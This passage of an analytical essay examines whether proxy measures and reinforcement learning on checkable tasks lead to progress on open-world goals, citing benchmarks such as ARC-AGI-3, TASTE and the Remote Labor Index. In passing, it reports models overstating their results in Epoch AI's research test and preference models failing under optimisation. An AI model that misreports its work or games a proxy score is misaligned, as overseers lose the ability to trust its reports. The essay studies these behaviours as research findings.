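$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{measure},\text{treatment})=P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{measure})$$

A substitute score can replace the goal when the treatment affects the outcome only through the measure. The drugs tested in CAST fell far short of this condition. Blood pressure comes closer, because several kinds of drug that lower it by different means also prevent strokes. These drug results are much better evidence than a correlation among untreated patients, because they show what happens when someone deliberately changes the measure.

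An early measure can be useful without passing such a strict test. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.5 with the final result, and a company picks whichever of 100 plans scores highest on it. On average, that plan will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the measure and 1.25 above the mean on the final result. That is half the gain the company would get by choosing based on the final results, and it could choose years sooner.

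The calculation assumes that the correlation holds among the highest-scoring plans, where preference models went wrong. One of Wei's conditions for a trainable task is that the check closely matches the quality of the solution. That match must also hold in the unusual cases that optimisation finds. Trainers can limit how far a policy moves from behaviour they have already checked, and keep measuring some final results to see whether the match still holds.

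Evidence about one group also may not apply to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's warning from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions. Similarly, a measure that predicted success for software companies could mislead an agent that runs a restaurant.

Checking whether an early measure predicts success requires the final results of many earlier cases. Thousands of companies start every year, so a model could learn from their records which first-year figures predict survival, at least while markets stay similar. Research directions are fewer and differ more from one another, and scientists may disagree for decades about which ones succeeded. An agent rewarded for citations could learn to write papers that people cite, and there might be no reliable record of whether the science had improved.

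## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-world goals?

If training on mathematics and code also made a language model better at everything else, the shortage of attempts at open-world goals would matter much less. The model might learn to choose research directions, for example, without practicing that task or being scored on it. Events in 2026 have made this objection hard to dismiss.

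### Two ways to do without practice

One way training on checkable tasks can help with open-world goals is *transfer*. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so training that makes it check its algebra may also make it check a budget. The benefit can be large even if the model never practises the open-world task, because a small gain in the reliability of each step greatly raises the chance of completing a long task.

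The other way to learn is within a single attempt, often called *in-context learning*. The model's parameters stay fixed, but what it has read and tried so far affects what it does next. Suppose an unfamiliar game has four buttons, one for each direction. A player who guesses that each button is for a different direction can work out the whole layout by pressing three. A policy gradient learner that starts from random parameters might need thousands of games to learn the layout, because it also has to discover that buttons move things.

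Skills are likely to transfer best when the new task resembles the old ones. In-context learning depends on getting feedback while the model can still change course. A model that presses a button can see the result immediately, but one running a ten-year research programme may not get feedback in time.

### Training on one task and testing on another

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on a card game in which it has to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised learning lowered it to 3.4%, apparently because the model had memorised the old rule. The gain from reinforcement learning was small, even though the new rule changed the game only slightly.

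*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether skills carry over between less similar tasks. The researchers tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other subjects. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using reinforcement learning for one version and supervised learning for another. The version trained by reinforcement learning did well in other subjects too, while supervised learning often made the model lose general skills. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can work through a very small change to a model.

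Transfer also seems to depend on what the base model already knows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in training text, even when they practised other subjects. They improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables only when they practised those subjects directly. In the text puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model did carry its habit of switching tools over to a rule on which it had never tried switching, but all the rules shared one structure.

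All of these studies tested their models on problems with known answers, so they measure how well skills carry over from one checkable task to another. That is a smaller change than going from a checkable task to an open-world goal such as founding a company.

### Mathematics without practice on the problem

The longest record of success is in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the most in any previous year was four.

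Many of the results came out on one day in October 2026, when OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it posed. The company supplied a complete proof for 42% of the 372 in Lean, the language AlphaProof also uses. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model worked mostly from a single prompt and used about three hours' worth of computation per solution.

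AlphaProof practiced on variants of each hard problem. OpenAI's model solved much harder problems than AlphaProof had, without this kind of practice, so it must have already had the necessary skills or developed them while it worked.

Searching for counterexamples can't account for most of the results. Guessing and checking may turn up a counterexample, but a general proof has to cover every case. Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

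It is harder to tell which problems remain out of reach, because OpenAI has not released data on the roughly 3,600 that its model did not solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Without that data, outsiders cannot tell whether the successes cluster in areas where existing methods only needed to be combined. Leech and colleagues describe one of the most important results, a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis, as making two existing methods compatible.

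In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. Independent mathematicians verified the 17 million lines of Lean code. In a letter reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work toward a combination of two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. In this case, a person chose the direction and the model did most of the work that followed.

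Commentators disagree about how far this ability extends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", in which he includes AI research. His prediction does not cover goals that no one can test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability does not generalise far beyond mathematics and code, so that a model could prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

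### Freelance projects

No program can score a product video or a set of architectural drawings, so the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) uses human judges. It contains 240 real freelance projects, half of which took a professional more than about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files the professional got. Judges compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

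The best agent in the original study succeeded on about six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of the same name. The other models in the company's table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. With 240 projects, chance can move a score of 41% by about six points either way, so it can't explain the increase.

This is the best evidence that progress has spread beyond tasks that can be checked automatically. But a freelance project still has a written brief and a result that a judge can inspect the same day. The client has also done much of the hard part by deciding what to ask for, whereas a founder has to work out which video, if any, the company needs.

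### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a task. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but R&D World reports that every leading AI model scored below 1%.

| Model | Date (2026) | Official setup | Setup adapted to the model |
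|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. The official one is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that a similar change also helped an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raising its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The earlier official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so some of the low scores in the spring were probably due to forgetting.

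ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions a person needs. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on the positions of objects and the rules it had worked out, in a shorthand it made up for each game. When the testers also let it run code, it wrote its own programs to simulate a game and plan moves.

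The model used a lot of computation to achieve this efficiency. Its runs on the test cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, while a human participant cost about $13 per game. The extra computation could still be worthwhile for open-world goals, because better computers make it cheaper but don't reduce the cost of a failed product launch.

ARC Prize cautions that the games don't represent how open-ended the real world is. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal. An agent that tests a guess sees the result on the next turn, even in a long game.

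### Which kind of learning should count?

These results bear on a dispute about *sample efficiency*, or how much a learner gains from each example or attempt. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an essay about sample efficiency, and critics objected that he had measured the wrong loop.

Learning can be measured in two loops. The outer loop is training, in which developers adjust the model's parameters over millions of attempts, far more than any person could make. The inner loop is how the trained model handles unfamiliar tasks. On the inner loop, GPT-6 Astra already does better than the median person in ARC-AGI-3's games. A company that uses a model cares mostly about the inner loop, because the developer has already paid for training.

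But what a model learns in the inner loop, during an attempt, is lost along with its record of that attempt unless someone saves its notes or trains on them, whereas a person who runs a shop for five years keeps the experience. The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups suggests that the quality of this record matters a great deal even in a short game. Learning is also slow when each observation takes years, even if the model needs only three.

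Toby Ord expected reinforcement learning to bring narrower gains than text training, because each attempt provides so little information. The jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index, which covers widely varied freelance projects, is evidence against this only if developers trained on a narrow range of tasks. Training on thousands of different tasks could make a model broadly capable through thousands of narrow gains.

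### Judging research before the results arrive

Choosing a research direction takes a kind of judgement that no quick check can confirm. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested it directly by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The answers came from experienced researchers:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals in response to each research question.
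2. Four researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.
3. The test kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and only where the researchers felt strongly confident.

This left 92 pairs. Another researcher would agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most models were close to chance, including some that led other benchmarks. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

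Each score could be off by about ten points, so the test is too small to separate models with similar scores. Distinguishing a model that is right 65% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time would take roughly 1,500 pairs for each. The models may also have had too little opportunity to think. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used very little text and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. *TASTE* reports some evidence that models gave too much weight to how closely each proposal fitted the question when both proposals answered the same one.

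The human labels also have limits. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked, so TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may share the same mistakes.

### Doing the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, in which agents carried out whole projects. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work.

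The agent's papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agent completed all of the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine expected errors that the agent could not resolve. The agent's first hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers.

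The agent misjudged what its results meant and what to do next. In one project it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other it tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no working signal existed. Both projects ended with more than half the money for the model unspent. When reviews by other AI systems pointed out basic flaws, the agent added caveats to its claims but kept its approach.

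Those reviews raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a reward for training, which might bring rapid progress. They had only two papers, both bad, so they could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything. Ordinary peer review would also make a noisy reward. When the same conference sent papers to two separate committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

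Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model does not explain them. Stronger models have been released since then, but nobody has yet published the same test on them.

Models can struggle with open-ended research even when it has a clear score. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method. Prime Intellect gave agents another research task with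 a clear measure of success and no internet access. Some made good progress by combining techniques similar to published ones, but none found a fundamentally new method.

If good ideas are rare and each experiment takes a lot of resources, an agent may never try an idea that scores well. Mathematics is different because a model can examine a possible argument by thinking about it, without waiting for an experiment to finish.

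Reports about work inside OpenAI describe a similar division of labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives the company's estimate that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks people give the agents. The agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs without help, but only 25% of assignments to write code for running models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents still rarely took part in high-level planning in August, though this may be because researchers prefer to do that work themselves.

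Researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. Two months later, some described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said an idea had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Others still complained that agents lack research taste, and one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

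### Three explanations

One explanation for the progress on messier work is that general skills carry over. Keeping good notes, testing a guess and noticing a mistake are useful in almost any project. ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence for this explanation, because its games are meant to be unfamiliar. TASTE is evidence against it. If one general ability were behind all the progress, the models that doubled the best score on freelance work should have become at least a little better at judging proposals, but they did not.

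Alternatively, developers may have built practice tasks that resemble more kinds of work. They could create thousands of mock freelance projects, or games modeled on those in ARC-AGI-3, some of which are public. A high score would then show that training includes more kinds of tasks, and Ord's expectation of narrow gains could still be right. Outsiders can't rule this out because leading developers don't publish full lists of their training tasks.

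These tasks may also have been easier to check than they looked. A model can watch the video it has made and compare it with the client's brief, and a game shows when a level is complete. Andrej Karpathy, whose conditions for trainable tasks include an automatic score, let an agent tune a small language model overnight. The agent found improvements he had missed in months of work by hand. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he doubts such gains will carry over smoothly to areas that are harder to measure.

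Quick checks explain the overall pattern best. Progress has been fastest where a model or a judge can soon see whether the work is good, and slowest where only time will tell. They can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Epoch AI's study had a clear score and still fell far short. All three causes are probably at work, but they lead to different forecasts for open-world goals, and two experiments could help to separate them:

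| Experiment | If general skills carry over | If similar practice explains the gains | If quick checks explain the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same base model again without any tasks that resemble the test | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Test judgements whose results took years to arrive, without similar practice | The trained model improves | No improvement | Little or no improvement |

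Only a developer could run the first experiment, because it requires control over the training tasks. The second needs decisions with known but unpublished results, because a model might already have read published ones. A drug company, for example, has files on projects it started ten years ago, including those it dropped. Researchers could show a model the evidence available at the start and ask which of two projects did better, testing it before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. A clear improvement over more than a thousand such pairs would be strong evidence that practice on checkable tasks can teach judgement about goals that take years to score.
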